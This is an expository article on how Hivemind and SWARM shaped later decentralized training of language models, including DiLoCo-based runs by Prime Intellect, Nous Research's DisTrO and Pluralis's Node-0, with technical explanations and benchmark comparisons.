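# The influence of Max Ryabinin's Hivemind and SWARM on later decentralized training of language models

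## Hivemind and SWARM, 2020–2023

Hivemind is an open-source library for training neural networks on computers that communicate over the ordinary internet, and SWARM is a method for splitting one large model across many such computers. Max Ryabinin, then a researcher at Yandex and the Higher School of Economics in Russia, built both with colleagues between 2020 and 2023. Later projects drew on this work to very different degrees. Prime Intellect ran Hivemind's code in OpenDiLoCo (2024), then wrote its own software for INTELLECT-1, whose technical report Ryabinin co-wrote. Pluralis adapted SWARM's design for Node-0. Nous Research's DisTrO, which addresses the same shortage of bandwidth by another method, draws on the earlier work least. Training over the internet has grown since 2023, but its largest runs are still far smaller than those in the leading companies' data centres.

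### Why training normally needs a data centre

To train a neural network, software repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples. The software then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the error, and an optimizer uses it to adjust the parameters. A single processor would need years to do this for a large language model, so teams divide the work among many graphics processors (GPUs).

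Under data parallelism, every worker (a GPU, a server or a small cluster that takes part in the run) holds the whole model, trains on different data and shares its updates. Workers usually share them through an all-reduce, after which every worker has the average of all the updates. In one version, each of N workers cuts its gradient into N pieces. The first worker collects everybody's first piece, averages them and sends the result back; the second worker does the same with the second pieces, and so on. This spreads the load evenly, and the traffic per worker barely grows as more join.

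Each worker must still send a lot of data. A model with a billion parameters has a gradient of 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and a worker with a 100 Mbit/s connection needs at least 160 seconds to send it once. Every worker must also finish its part. If each of 512 workers has a 0.5% chance of dropping out during the exchange, all of them finish only about 8% of the time (0.995 to the power 512).

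Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among workers, which pass intermediate results (activations) from one to the next. Gradients travel back along the same chain. To reduce idle time, the software splits each batch into microbatches, so the first worker can start on the second microbatch while the second worker processes the first. This makes it possible to train models too big for any single machine, but the chain runs only as fast as its slowest worker or connection. If one worker drops out, its layers are lost and training stops.

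### From Learning@home to Hivemind

In *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020), Ryabinin and Gusev asked whether volunteers' home computers could train large neural networks. They estimated that 100,000 desktops at $2,500 each would have far more raw computing power than a cluster costing the same $250 million. But the desktops would have connections of about 100 Mbit/s and delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds, and Ryabinin and Gusev expected 5–20% of the machines to fail at least once a day.

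Ryabinin and Gusev designed Learning@home for models with mixture-of-experts layers, which consist of many small sub-networks ("experts"). A small gating function scores the experts for each input, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Learning@home spreads the experts over the volunteers' machines. If a chosen expert fails to respond, the software leaves it out and rescales the weights of the others so that they still add up to one.

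With perhaps a million experts, scoring each one separately would take too much computation. The two authors therefore gave each expert a place on a grid and computed its score by adding one number for each coordinate. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the gating function needs only 2,000 numbers to rank a million experts. Workers find the machine that holds a chosen expert through a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table spread over all participants, without a central server. Each machine needs to keep track of only a few others, and the number of requests per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of machines. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent also use DHTs.

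The experiments were small. On four GPUs with artificial delays, Learning@home kept nearly its full speed as the delay approached 200 milliseconds, while an ordinary chain of workers slowed down quickly. Results were similar on three rented GPUs in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe. Ryabinin and Gusev also trained models on handwritten digits and on WikiText-2, a small collection of text, while a tenth of the requests to experts failed. The failures improved the result on WikiText-2, which they attributed to less overfitting of the limited data. The experiments did not show that the method would work for a large language model, and the method did not help train models without experts.

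The prototype grew into a general library. GitPedia's *Hivemind*, a copy of the project's public description, lists Ryabinin and nine other authors: Alexander Borzunov, Alexey Bukhtiyarov, Artem Chumachenko, Michael Diskin, Anton Gusev, Denis Mazur, Vsevolod Plokhotnyuk, Pavel Samygin and Anton Sinitsin. The library still supported mixture-of-experts, but averaging between workers that each hold the whole model mattered most for later projects.

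A user of Hivemind writes normal training code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and wraps the usual optimizer in Hivemind's own. There is no master node. The wrapped optimizer finds other workers through the DHT and counts the examples that all of them have processed together. When the count reaches a target (10,000 in Hivemind's *Quick Start*), the workers gather and average their weights. If the averaging stalls, they give up after a set time and continue. A new worker needs the address of one worker already in the run and downloads the current state of the model before contributing. Workers can either make one large synchronized update or update their own copies and average the parameters in the background, a choice that became important later. *Petals* (2022), a system for running large models on pooled machines, builds on the same library.

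### Averaging in small groups

A library for volunteers could not depend on an all-reduce that any one volunteer could break. In *Moshpit SGD*, Ryabinin, Gorbunov, Plokhotnyuk and Gennady Pekhimenko (2021) replaced the single large exchange with several small ones. With nine workers in a three-by-three grid, each row averages its numbers in the first round, and each column does so in the second. Every worker then has the average of all nine, having exchanged data with only four others. In general, M<sup>d</sup> workers in groups of M need d rounds.

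The protocol cannot keep workers in a regular grid while machines join and leave, so it requires any two workers that have just shared a group to join different groups in the next round. During the all-reduce, each worker in a group handles a different piece of the numbers being combined, and the index of that piece determines which group the worker looks up in the DHT for the next round. A failure spoils only one group's round.

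Under these conditions the average is no longer exact, but the error shrinks quickly. In a simplified version with random groups, each round provably multiplies the expected squared disagreement between workers by (r − 1)/N + r/N², where N is the number of workers and r the number of groups. With 1,024 workers in 32 groups, about 3% of the disagreement remains after each round.

In simulations with 512 to 1,024 workers, ordinary all-reduce needed a prohibitive number of retries once each worker's failure rate reached 0.5%. Ryabinin and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a language model of 18 million parameters, on preemptible GPUs, which are cheap to rent because the provider may take them back at any moment. Between 30 and 66 GPUs were active at a time, spread over three continents. The run was 1.5 times as fast as one on eight V100s, which were high-end data-centre GPUs at the time,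 and cost less per hour, but the preemptible GPUs together had almost three times the raw computing power of the V100s.

Plain averaging of the weights failed to converge in this experiment, so the team computed "pseudo-gradients" from the change in the weights and fed these to the optimizer. The paper's general algorithm also lets workers take several steps alone between averaging rounds, a pattern central to the later DiLoCo method.

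### The Bengali run

In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) used the library with real volunteers. The paper has sixteen authors: Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and Ryabinin; Lucile Saulnier, Quentin Lhoest, Albert Villanova del Moral, Yacine Jernite and Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face; Pekhimenko of the University of Toronto; and Sinitsin, Borzunov, Mazur, Dmitry Popov, Maxim Kashirin, Dmitry Pyrkin and Ilia Kobelev.

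Their system fixes the total batch size in advance. Each device computes gradients at its own pace until the group reaches that total, and then the devices average their gradients and take one step, so the training is mathematically equivalent to ordinary large-batch training. About twice a minute, the software solves a small optimization problem to decide which devices should compute and which should use their bandwidth for averaging. On a mixture of fast servers and slower workstations, this made averaging 1.9 times as fast as a plain all-reduce. Most home computers are behind routers that block incoming connections, so the system can use a third machine to help set up a direct connection or to relay traffic.

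Thirty Bengali speakers and ten outside collaborators trained sahajBERT, a version of ALBERT-large, on Bengali text. They contributed 91 devices, mostly intermittently, with 15 to 35 active at most times. The organizers added 16 preemptible cloud GPUs. Training took eight days, 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100s. The average volunteer's device used about 7 gigabytes of traffic per hour, comparable to streaming high-quality video.

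sahajBERT scored 95.5 at recognizing names in text, against 96.5 for XLM-R Large, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters trained on five hundred data-centre GPUs. sahajBERT scored higher at classifying news articles, 92.0 to 90.1. That is a strong result for volunteers, but the choice of model helped. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so sahajBERT had only 17 million parameters to average, and Diskin and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of architecture avoids the worst of the communication problem. They also admitted only participants on an approved list. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up that invited conference viewers to help train a text-to-image model similar to OpenAI's DALL-E.

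### The square-cube law

In all this work after Learning@home, each worker had to fit the whole model in memory. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Tim Dettmers, Diskin and Borzunov went back to pipeline parallelism to escape that limit. They argued that slow links hurt a pipeline less as the model gets bigger, because multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result contains only n² numbers to send. They called this the square-cube law.

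A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. A typical layer has about 12d² parameters and uses each in one multiplication and one addition per token, so its forward pass takes about 24d² operations per token. The layer then sends d numbers to the next one, which works out to about 24d operations for each number sent.

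| Width d | Operations per token | Numbers sent per token | Operations per number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 25 million | 1,024 | 24,576 |
| 4,096 | 403 million | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 3.6 billion | 12,288 | 294,912 |

Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplies the computation by sixteen and the traffic by four, so workers do four times as much computation for each number they send. (The formula omits the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text.) Putting several layers on one worker also increases the computation per number sent, because only the last layer has to send anything over the network.

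Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with V100s on 500 Mbit/s connections. They measured compute utilization, the share of time workers spend computing rather than waiting for communication. With one layer per worker, utilization was 18% at a width of 768, 32% at 4,096 and 82% at 12,288. It was 90% with three layers of width 4,096 per worker and activations cut to 8 bits per number. An added delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, lowered utilization from 90% to 72% in the three-layer setup, from 82% to 60% at a width of 12,288, and from 18% to under 3% at a width of 768.

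The law applies only to activations. Workers that hold the same layers must still average their gradients, and that traffic grows with the number of parameters. SWARM therefore also depends on large batches to keep the averaging infrequent.

### How SWARM works

An ordinary pipeline has one worker for each stage, which is a block of consecutive layers. SWARM has a group of interchangeable workers at each stage, all with the same weights. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, take each microbatch through the model one stage at a time. They look up in the DHT which workers currently serve the next stage, so microbatches don't follow a fixed chain of workers.

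The trainer sends more microbatches to faster workers. It keeps a running average of each worker's response time and a tally of the time it has already assigned to that worker, and sends each microbatch to the worker with the lowest tally. A worker that takes half as long as another therefore receives twice as many microbatches. *SWARM Parallelism* describes the routes as random ("stochastic wiring"), but in its published procedure each choice follows this rule, and the paths vary because response times change and many trainers choose independently. Nearby machines respond sooner, so traffic tends to stay local without a map of the network.

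If a worker does not respond, the trainer sends the microbatch to another worker at the same stage and stops using the first one until it announces itself again in the DHT. The gradients accumulated by the failed worker are lost, so the others process extra examples to complete the batch. The workers within each stage then average their gradients by all-reduce and take an optimizer step. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one live worker and at least one trainer is running.

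When workers leave, one stage may still end up short of them, which slows the whole model to that stage's pace. Every five minutes in the main experiment, the workers compared the lengths of their queues through the DHT. The least busy worker in the least loaded stage then moved to the most loaded stage and downloaded that stage's weights. In a simulation using a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving, throughput in the last hour was 89% of the best possible with rebalancing, compared with 45% without it.

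### What the experiments showed

For the main experiment, the team trained a language model on 400 preemptible T4s, low-power data-centre GPUs, for about four weeks. The model had 1.01 billion parameters and three stages. Each stage applied a single set of layer weights sixteen times, so the model needed as much computation as one with about 13 billion parameters without weight sharing. Its learning curve resembled that of a conventional data-parallel run on 128 A100s, which are much faster GPUs. This is good evidence that SWARM's routing and slightly delayed updates do not harm learning.

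Ryabinin and colleagues give the network speed as under 200 Mbit/s, but in a separate load test they found that a T4 needs about 318 Mbit/s up and 398 Mbit/s down to stay fully busy, plus roughly another 100 Mbit/s for averaging and other traffic. In that test the T4s reached 92% of the speed they would have had on a perfect network. Much of this efficiency came from sharing weights between layers. With ordinary layers, which share no weights, the figure fell to 46%, and for A100s to 32%.

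The team also compared SWARM with two established systems on 16 identical V100s with 500 Mbit/s connections. GPipe is a conventional pipeline. ZeRO-Offload lets each worker handle the whole model by keeping part of it in ordinary memory outside the GPU. The table shows how many minutes each system took to process 6,250 sequences of 512 tokens, with no added delay and with about 100 milliseconds of added delay.

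| Model | SWARM | GPipe | ZeRO-Offload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 4,096 | 44 / 48 | 40 / 109 | 34 / 34 |
| 4 layers, width 12,288 | 168 / 187 | 165 / 218 | 273 / 273 |
| 48 layers with shared weights, width 4,096 | 432 / 453 | 420 / 602 | 372 / 372 |

SWARM handled delay far better than GPipe and was faster than ZeRO-Offload on the widest layers. But ZeRO-Offload was faster on the 48-layer design, which the team used in its main experiment. SWARM is most useful on mixed, unreliable machines, where the team considered the other systems unusable. It was also cheaper for training a small ALBERT model to a set level of error, at $498 on 32 preemptible T4s compared with $1,374 on eight reliable V100s. The team advised against using SWARM for models under a billion parameters or on uniform, dependable clusters.

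Compressing the activations to 8 bits barely reduced quality, but compressing them to a quarter of their size with a learned projection raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.7 to 28.9 in a small four-stage model. Pluralis's later changes to SWARM were meant to address this problem.

By the end of 2023 the group had not trained a model with billions of separate parameters over the internet. Its billion-parameter run used rented cloud machines under one team's control, so it tested SWARM against failures but not against participants who might cheat. The volunteers' Bengali model was about sixty times smaller. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes as a limitation that volunteers had no reason to take part beyond interest in the project. Hivemind is still maintained, though slowly. PyPI's *hivemind 1.1.12* (2026) lists a release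 on 3 January 2026, which was still the newest when GitPedia copied the project's description on 16 June.

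## Prime Intellect, 2024: OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools GPUs from many providers, set out in 2024 to train large open models on computers around the world. That April, its survey *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) presented SWARM and Hivemind as open ways to do this, in contrast to Google, which had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres joined by its own fast network. In theory, SWARM performed the same computation as ordinary training, which reduced the risk of a worse model. But nobody had measured its efficiency on models above 10 billion parameters, and Prime Intellect considered SWARM's code a research project unsuited to production. The company already offered customers a ready-made installation of Hivemind.

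For its own training, Prime Intellect chose another method from the survey, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, and first used Hivemind to run it.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train a language model on several clusters with poor connections between them. DiLoCo is a form of data parallelism in which each worker may be a whole cluster. Training proceeds in rounds:

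1. All workers start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps alone, on its own share of the data, and arrives at its own weights, θ<sub>i</sub>. It uses AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. H is typically 500.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result, Δ<sub>i</sub> = θ − θ<sub>i</sub>, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
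5. An outer step updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum, which also takes account of the direction of earlier rounds. In a common form, v ← 0.9v + Δ, and then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v). The next round starts from the new θ.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Averaging the two models would give 0.92. The first outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, which moves the weight slightly further, to 0.894. If the average pseudo-gradient is 0.08 again in the next round, the step grows to about 0.152. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, this method worked much better than plain averaging.

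Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) point out in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* that each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism. DiLoCo reduces communication by making the exchange only once every H steps.

In the main experiment, eight workers continued training a partly trained model of 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computation and 500 times the communication. Ordinary training for eight times as many steps reached a better perplexity, 14.72, but took eight times as long. When each worker's pseudo-gradient had a 50% chance of being lost in transit, DiLoCo's perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even though the workers had different kinds of data. Adding workers beyond eight helped little. The largest model had 400 million parameters.

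DiLoCo is a separate invention from Hivemind. Douillard and colleagues built on federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model without sharing their data. Researchers in that field had already used pseudo-gradients and outer optimizers. Douillard and colleagues also cited Ryabinin's work, giving Petals and the paper on the Bengali run as examples of shared computing pools that can change greatly in size. They listed the Bengali paper and *Moshpit SGD* among earlier uses of local training for language models "without outer optimization".

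That description fits neither paper well. The Bengali volunteers' devices averaged their gradients before every update, so they did no separate local training. *Moshpit SGD* did feed pseudo-gradients to an optimizer in its ALBERT training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which describes a later version that exchanges the model in parts, cites the same three works as examples of earlier distributed systems for language models. Ryabinin's influence on these DeepMind papers is limited to citations.

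### OpenDiLoCo runs on Hivemind

In July 2024, *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) introduced an open implementation of DiLoCo in two versions. The simpler one used NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for exchanging data between GPUs. NCCL cannot connect machines across networks whose routers translate private addresses into public ones, so this version could not run over the internet. The other version could do so because it used Hivemind.

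In Prime Intellect's *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), Hivemind supplied the DHT, the all-reduce and the tolerance of workers dropping out. Jaghouar and colleagues added DiLoCo's inner and outer optimizers and wrapped them in a single object so that existing training programs could use them. PyTorch's FSDP coordinated the GPUs within each worker. OpenDiLoCo's instructions begin with a Hivemind script that starts the DHT. The team also thanked Ryabinin for his guidance and help with Hivemind.

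The team first repeated DeepMind's experiment with a model of 150 million parameters, then moved to one with 1.1 billion. In the table, lower perplexity is better, and the data-parallel runs used the same total computation as DiLoCo.

| Model | Workers | Inner steps | DiLoCo | Data parallelism | One worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 500 | 13.73 | 13.68 | 16.17 |
| 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | 10.76 | 10.52 | 11.85 |
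| 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 11.14 | 10.52 | 11.85 |

With eight DiLoCo workers, the smaller model was well behind data parallelism halfway through its 88,000 steps but nearly matched it by the end. The larger model trained for 44,000 steps with batches four times as big, so with 500 inner steps its workers synchronized only a quarter as often for the same amount of text. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested this as the reason for its weaker result, and synchronizing every 125 steps closed more than half of the gap. In a workshop abstract for *OpenDiLoCo*, they described the method as effective "in specific scenarios" and not necessarily a replacement for standard training.

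They then ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model on four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each worker was a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU at the time, rented from a different cloud company. The connections between them ranged from 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The workers trained alone for about 67.5 minutes and then took 300 seconds on average to combine their progress, so communication took up 6.9% of the time. Each inner step took about 8 seconds, so if the workers had averaged after every step at the same speed, they would have spent about 97% of their time waiting.

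### PRIME replaces Hivemind

For its next model, INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect kept DiLoCo but wrote a new framework called PRIME. The model had 10 billion parameters, nine times as many as the largest OpenDiLoCo model. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited others to contribute computing power. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the technical details.

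| Task | OpenDiLoCo, with Hivemind | INTELLECT-1, with PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of workers | DHT spread over the workers | Master key-value store that receives heartbeats |
| Connecting workers | Direct peer-to-peer links | Gloo, a communication library, over a virtual private network (VPN) |
| Storing the model within a worker | A whole copy on each GPU | One copy split among the worker's GPUs |
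| Averaging pseudo-gradients | Hivemind's all-reduce, with 16-bit numbers in the intercontinental run | Prime Intellect's own all-reduce, with 8-bit numbers |

Under PRIME, every worker sent a heartbeat signal to the master store every two seconds. If none arrived for six seconds, the software removed the worker from the group. If a worker failed during an all-reduce, the others retried the operation without it. This gave PRIME much of Hivemind's tolerance of dropouts, but the master store reintroduced a central component that Hivemind had avoided.

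Gloo can only connect machines on a private network, so all workers joined a VPN from Tailscale, which made distant servers appear to be on one local network. The workers passed data around a ring, whose speed depends on its slowest link. Because connections sometimes slowed down without warning, a background program kept measuring them and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible.

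PRIME had to split, or shard, the model because training it took more memory than one GPU has. At 32 bits per number, the weights, the gradient and AdamW's two running averages take 16 bytes per parameter. For 10 billion parameters, that is 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100. PRIME divided them among the eight GPUs in each server and kept the data for the outer step in the server's ordinary memory. Each server still held a complete model, so training across servers was data parallel. GPUs in different servers that held the same part of the model averaged it over separate connections, which made transfers up to eight times as fast on some machines.

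OpenDiLoCo could not easily have done this. In the 1.1-billion-parameter experiments, Jaghouar and colleagues had turned sharding off because Hivemind's averaging component was incompatible with PyTorch's sharded tensors. Prime Intellect gave no explicit reason for leaving Hivemind in either the launch announcement or the technical report, so this incompatibility cannot be assumed to be the reason. In the announcement, the company did report up to 40 times OpenDiLoCo's bandwidth utilization between comparable data centres. It later stopped maintaining OpenDiLoCo and directed users to PRIME, according to SourcePulse's *OpenDiloco by PrimeIntellect-ai*.

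### What remained of Ryabinin's work

PRIME copied a compression method from Hivemind. To reduce traffic, workers sent pseudo-gradients as 8-bit numbers, a method Jaghouar and colleagues credited to "Ryabinin et al. (2020)", their reference for the Hivemind library. For each block of numbers, the software computes the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets, then replaces each number with the index of its bucket, which fits in 8 bits. The receiver looks up the average value of that bucket in a short table. Values outside the range go into the first or last bucket, so a few outliers cannot make all the buckets too wide.

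Each worker converted the 8-bit numbers it received back to 32 bits, added its own values and compressed the sum again before passing it around the ring. Adding the 8-bit numbers directly would have lost precision at every step. Prime Intellect wrote its own code for this process, which ran more than 60 times as fast as the equivalent PyTorch operations.

Ryabinin, by then at Together AI, was also one of the report's twelve authors, although the INTELLECT-1 run did not use his library. Prime Intellect thanked him for research advice in *INTELLECT-1 Release*, its announcement of the finished model.

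The VPN was a bottleneck, particularly between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues wrote in the report that an all-reduce over public internet addresses, similar to Hivemind's, would have improved performance. However, they had started writing their own communication library, PCCL, and did not plan to return to Hivemind. PCCL was meant to handle workers joining and leaving and to choose routes based on bandwidth.

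### The INTELLECT-1 run

INTELLECT-1 trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing power. The run started with four workers and grew to as many as 14, each with eight H100s. The workers were in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it the world's largest public distributed training run in his newsletter, Import AI (2024).

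INTELLECT-1's workers synchronized every 100 inner steps, exchanging 10 gigabytes of 8-bit numbers each time. Ordinary data parallelism with 32-bit gradients would exchange 40 gigabytes at every step, or 4,000 gigabytes over 100 steps. This is the 400-fold saving that Prime Intellect reported, with a factor of 100 from synchronizing less often and a factor of 4 from using fewer bits. Compared with data parallelism using 16-bit gradients, the saving would be 200-fold.

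One hundred inner steps took 38 minutes. The time needed for the exchange depended on where the workers were:

| Location of workers | Median time for averaging | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| North America, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

At launch, Prime Intellect had given a figure of 98%, with less than a minute for averaging. The later percentages are calculated from the two times alone (for example, 2,280 seconds of training out of 2,749 is 83%), so they leave out other interruptions, such as those caused by new workers joining every few days. The team originally planned to have new workers download the model while the others kept training, but this caused small jumps in the error, so they paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes each time instead. Training generally continued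 when individual workers dropped out, but when four out of twelve did so at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

Jaghouar and colleagues compared the result with open models that other teams had trained in data centres. The table shows some models trained on the same number of tokens. MMLU tests knowledge across many academic subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. All scores are percentages.

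| Model | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 billion | 26.8 | 77.4 | 46.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as LLaMA-7B, a smaller model that Meta had released in early 2023, and clearly worse than LLaMA-13B. This showed that a 10-billion-parameter model could learn normally under these conditions. INTELLECT-1 was not competitive in late 2024, which the team attributed to competing models having been trained on about ten times as many tokens.

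### The missing baseline

Prime Intellect described the result as "comparable performance at the 10B scale" to traditional data parallelism. The benchmark scores cannot establish this, because the models in the table differ in size, training data and design. A direct test would have required training the same model on the same data in a single data centre, which Prime Intellect did not do. Its only such comparison above a billion parameters was the OpenDiLoCo experiment, in which DiLoCo performed somewhat worse.

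In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) trained 10-billion-parameter models with data parallelism and with DiLoCo, using the same 200 billion tokens. Data parallelism ended with a loss, or prediction error, of 2.090, while DiLoCo reached 2.086 with two workers and 2.096 with four. OpenDiLoCo's results can be compared with these by converting perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss. Its best result at 1.1 billion parameters corresponds to a gap of about 0.023, nearly four times the 0.006 gap in Google's four-worker run.

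This makes it plausible that DiLoCo reduced INTELLECT-1's quality only a little, but Google's conditions were easier. Google used at most four workers at this size and synchronized them every 30 steps, while INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 workers and synchronized them every 100 steps. More workers made Google's results worse. With eight, the loss at 2.4 billion parameters was 1.1% higher than with data parallelism, down from 3.9% for the smallest model. Epoch AI estimated from Google's data in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

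## Nous Research and Pluralis, 2024–2025: DisTrO and Node-0

DiLoCo saves bandwidth because its workers communicate rarely. In August 2024 Nous Research, a company known for its open Hermes language models, presented DisTrO, in which workers communicate at every step but send very little. Nous cited SWARM, while Pluralis, another start-up, built on Hivemind's code and SWARM's pipeline design so that people could contribute GPUs too small to hold a whole model.

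### DisTrO

In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on 32 H100s, using 105 billion tokens each time and changing only the optimizer.

| | AdamW with all-reduce | DisTrO |
|---|---|---|
| Data received per GPU at each step | 74.4 GB | 86.8 MB |
| Final loss | 2.449 | 2.373 |
| Training time | 17.1 hours | 19.8 hours |

DisTrO reached a lower loss than the baseline while each GPU received 857 times less data per step, 86.8 megabytes instead of 74.4 gigabytes. However, the larger figure is the size of 31 complete gradients, one from each of the other GPUs. An all-reduce that divides the gradient into pieces needs only about 4.7 gigabytes, which would make the reduction about 54-fold. At 100 Mbit/s, a worker would need 6.9 seconds to receive DisTrO's 86.8 megabytes, more than twice as long as a whole step took in the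 test.

The report did not explain the method. Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, described the optimizer on which DisTrO builds:

1. Each worker adds its new gradient to its own momentum, a running sum in which older gradients gradually fade.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks, for example of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies a cosine transform, as JPEG compression does for images. This expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns.
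3. It sends only the largest coefficients, which give the strengths of the strongest patterns, and their positions. Sending 32 of a block's 4,096 coefficients reduces the data 128-fold.
4. It subtracts what it has sent from its momentum. The remainder stays there and may grow large enough to send later.
5. Each worker combines everyone's coefficients, reverses the transform and updates its weights.

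For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, DisTrO and DiLoCo compare as follows:

| | DisTrO | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| How often workers send data | Every step | Typically every 500 steps |
| Size of one worker's contribution | 2.8 MB | 2.4 GB at 16 bits per number |
| What each worker holds | The whole model | The whole model |

DiLoCo's 2.4 gigabytes average out to 4.8 megabytes per step over 500 steps, so DisTrO does not clearly save more traffic. DisTrO's advantage is that workers never train alone for long. The DisTrO report did not compare the two, but a revised version of the DeMo paper did, using a 300-million-parameter model and eight workers. DeMo had lower perplexity than DiLoCo at similar compression, although carefully tuned AdamW beat DeMo after the same number of updates. Each worker's downloads grow with the number of workers, so Peng and colleagues intended DeMo mainly for a few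 data centres.

The only documented sign of Hivemind's or SWARM's influence on Nous Research's work is one citation in the DisTrO report, which lists SWARM among several methods that developers might adapt to work with DisTrO on GPUs with less memory. The DeMo paper cites neither Hivemind nor SWARM. Nous later built Psyche, a network for training models with DisTrO that uses the Iroh library to connect machines and a program on the Solana blockchain to coordinate them. Nous's *Democratizing AI*, which describes Psyche, does not mention Hivemind or SWARM either.

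### Node-0's starting point

In 2025, Pluralis used a system called Node-0 to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calls Hivemind "critical" and writes that the company, with its limited resources, could not have built its software without it. Pluralis took the distributed hash table (DHT), the averaging and the communication between workers from Hivemind, and used Hivemind's mixture-of-experts code to spread the model's layers over many machines. Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, a system in which models learn by criticizing one another's answers, also uses Hivemind to pass messages between participants.

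Snewin credits SWARM as the foundation of Node-0's architecture. Node-0 kept SWARM's groups of interchangeable workers and its separate trainers. But Pluralis ran into Hivemind's limits as it moved to larger models, newer architectures and more participants, and had to change much of what it had adopted.

### Compressing activations

Snewin uses a 7.5-billion-parameter model to illustrate the main problem. The model has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, with 4 bytes per number, the activations take up 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 67 megabytes. A worker with a 100 Mbit/s connection needs about 5 seconds to send them. If every layer is on a different worker, the transfers for a single forward pass take almost three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of passes. With 100-fold compression, each transfer takes about 0.05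 seconds, and all the transfers for a pass take less than two seconds.

Methods for compressing gradients in data parallelism do not work well for the activations passed along a pipeline. Each layer uses the previous layer's output, so small errors build up. SWARM's learned projection raised perplexity considerably even at 4-fold compression. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues solved this by changing the model so that a worker could compress its activations without error.

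A transformer layer adds its output to its input, and two of its weight matrices, called projection matrices, produce that output. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict these matrices so that every layer's output is a combination of the same k patterns, where k is much smaller than the model's width d. Adding these outputs together gives another combination of the same patterns, so k numbers per token are enough to describe everything the layers have added.

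The activations X therefore consist of this sum and a fixed part E, which depends only on the tokens and their positions. Every worker has a copy of the k patterns as a matrix U, with d rows and k columns. The sender subtracts E and multiplies the rest by U:

C = (X − E)U

It sends C, which has only k numbers per token. The receiver looks up E for itself and recovers the activations exactly:

X = CUᵀ + E

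With d = 4,096 and k = 41, C is about 100 times smaller than X. Workers compress the gradients sent back through the pipeline in the same way. The team also tried restricting the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, but this harmed the model. The team therefore gave each embedding a fixed, unrestricted part, which belongs to E, and a trainable part made from the k patterns.

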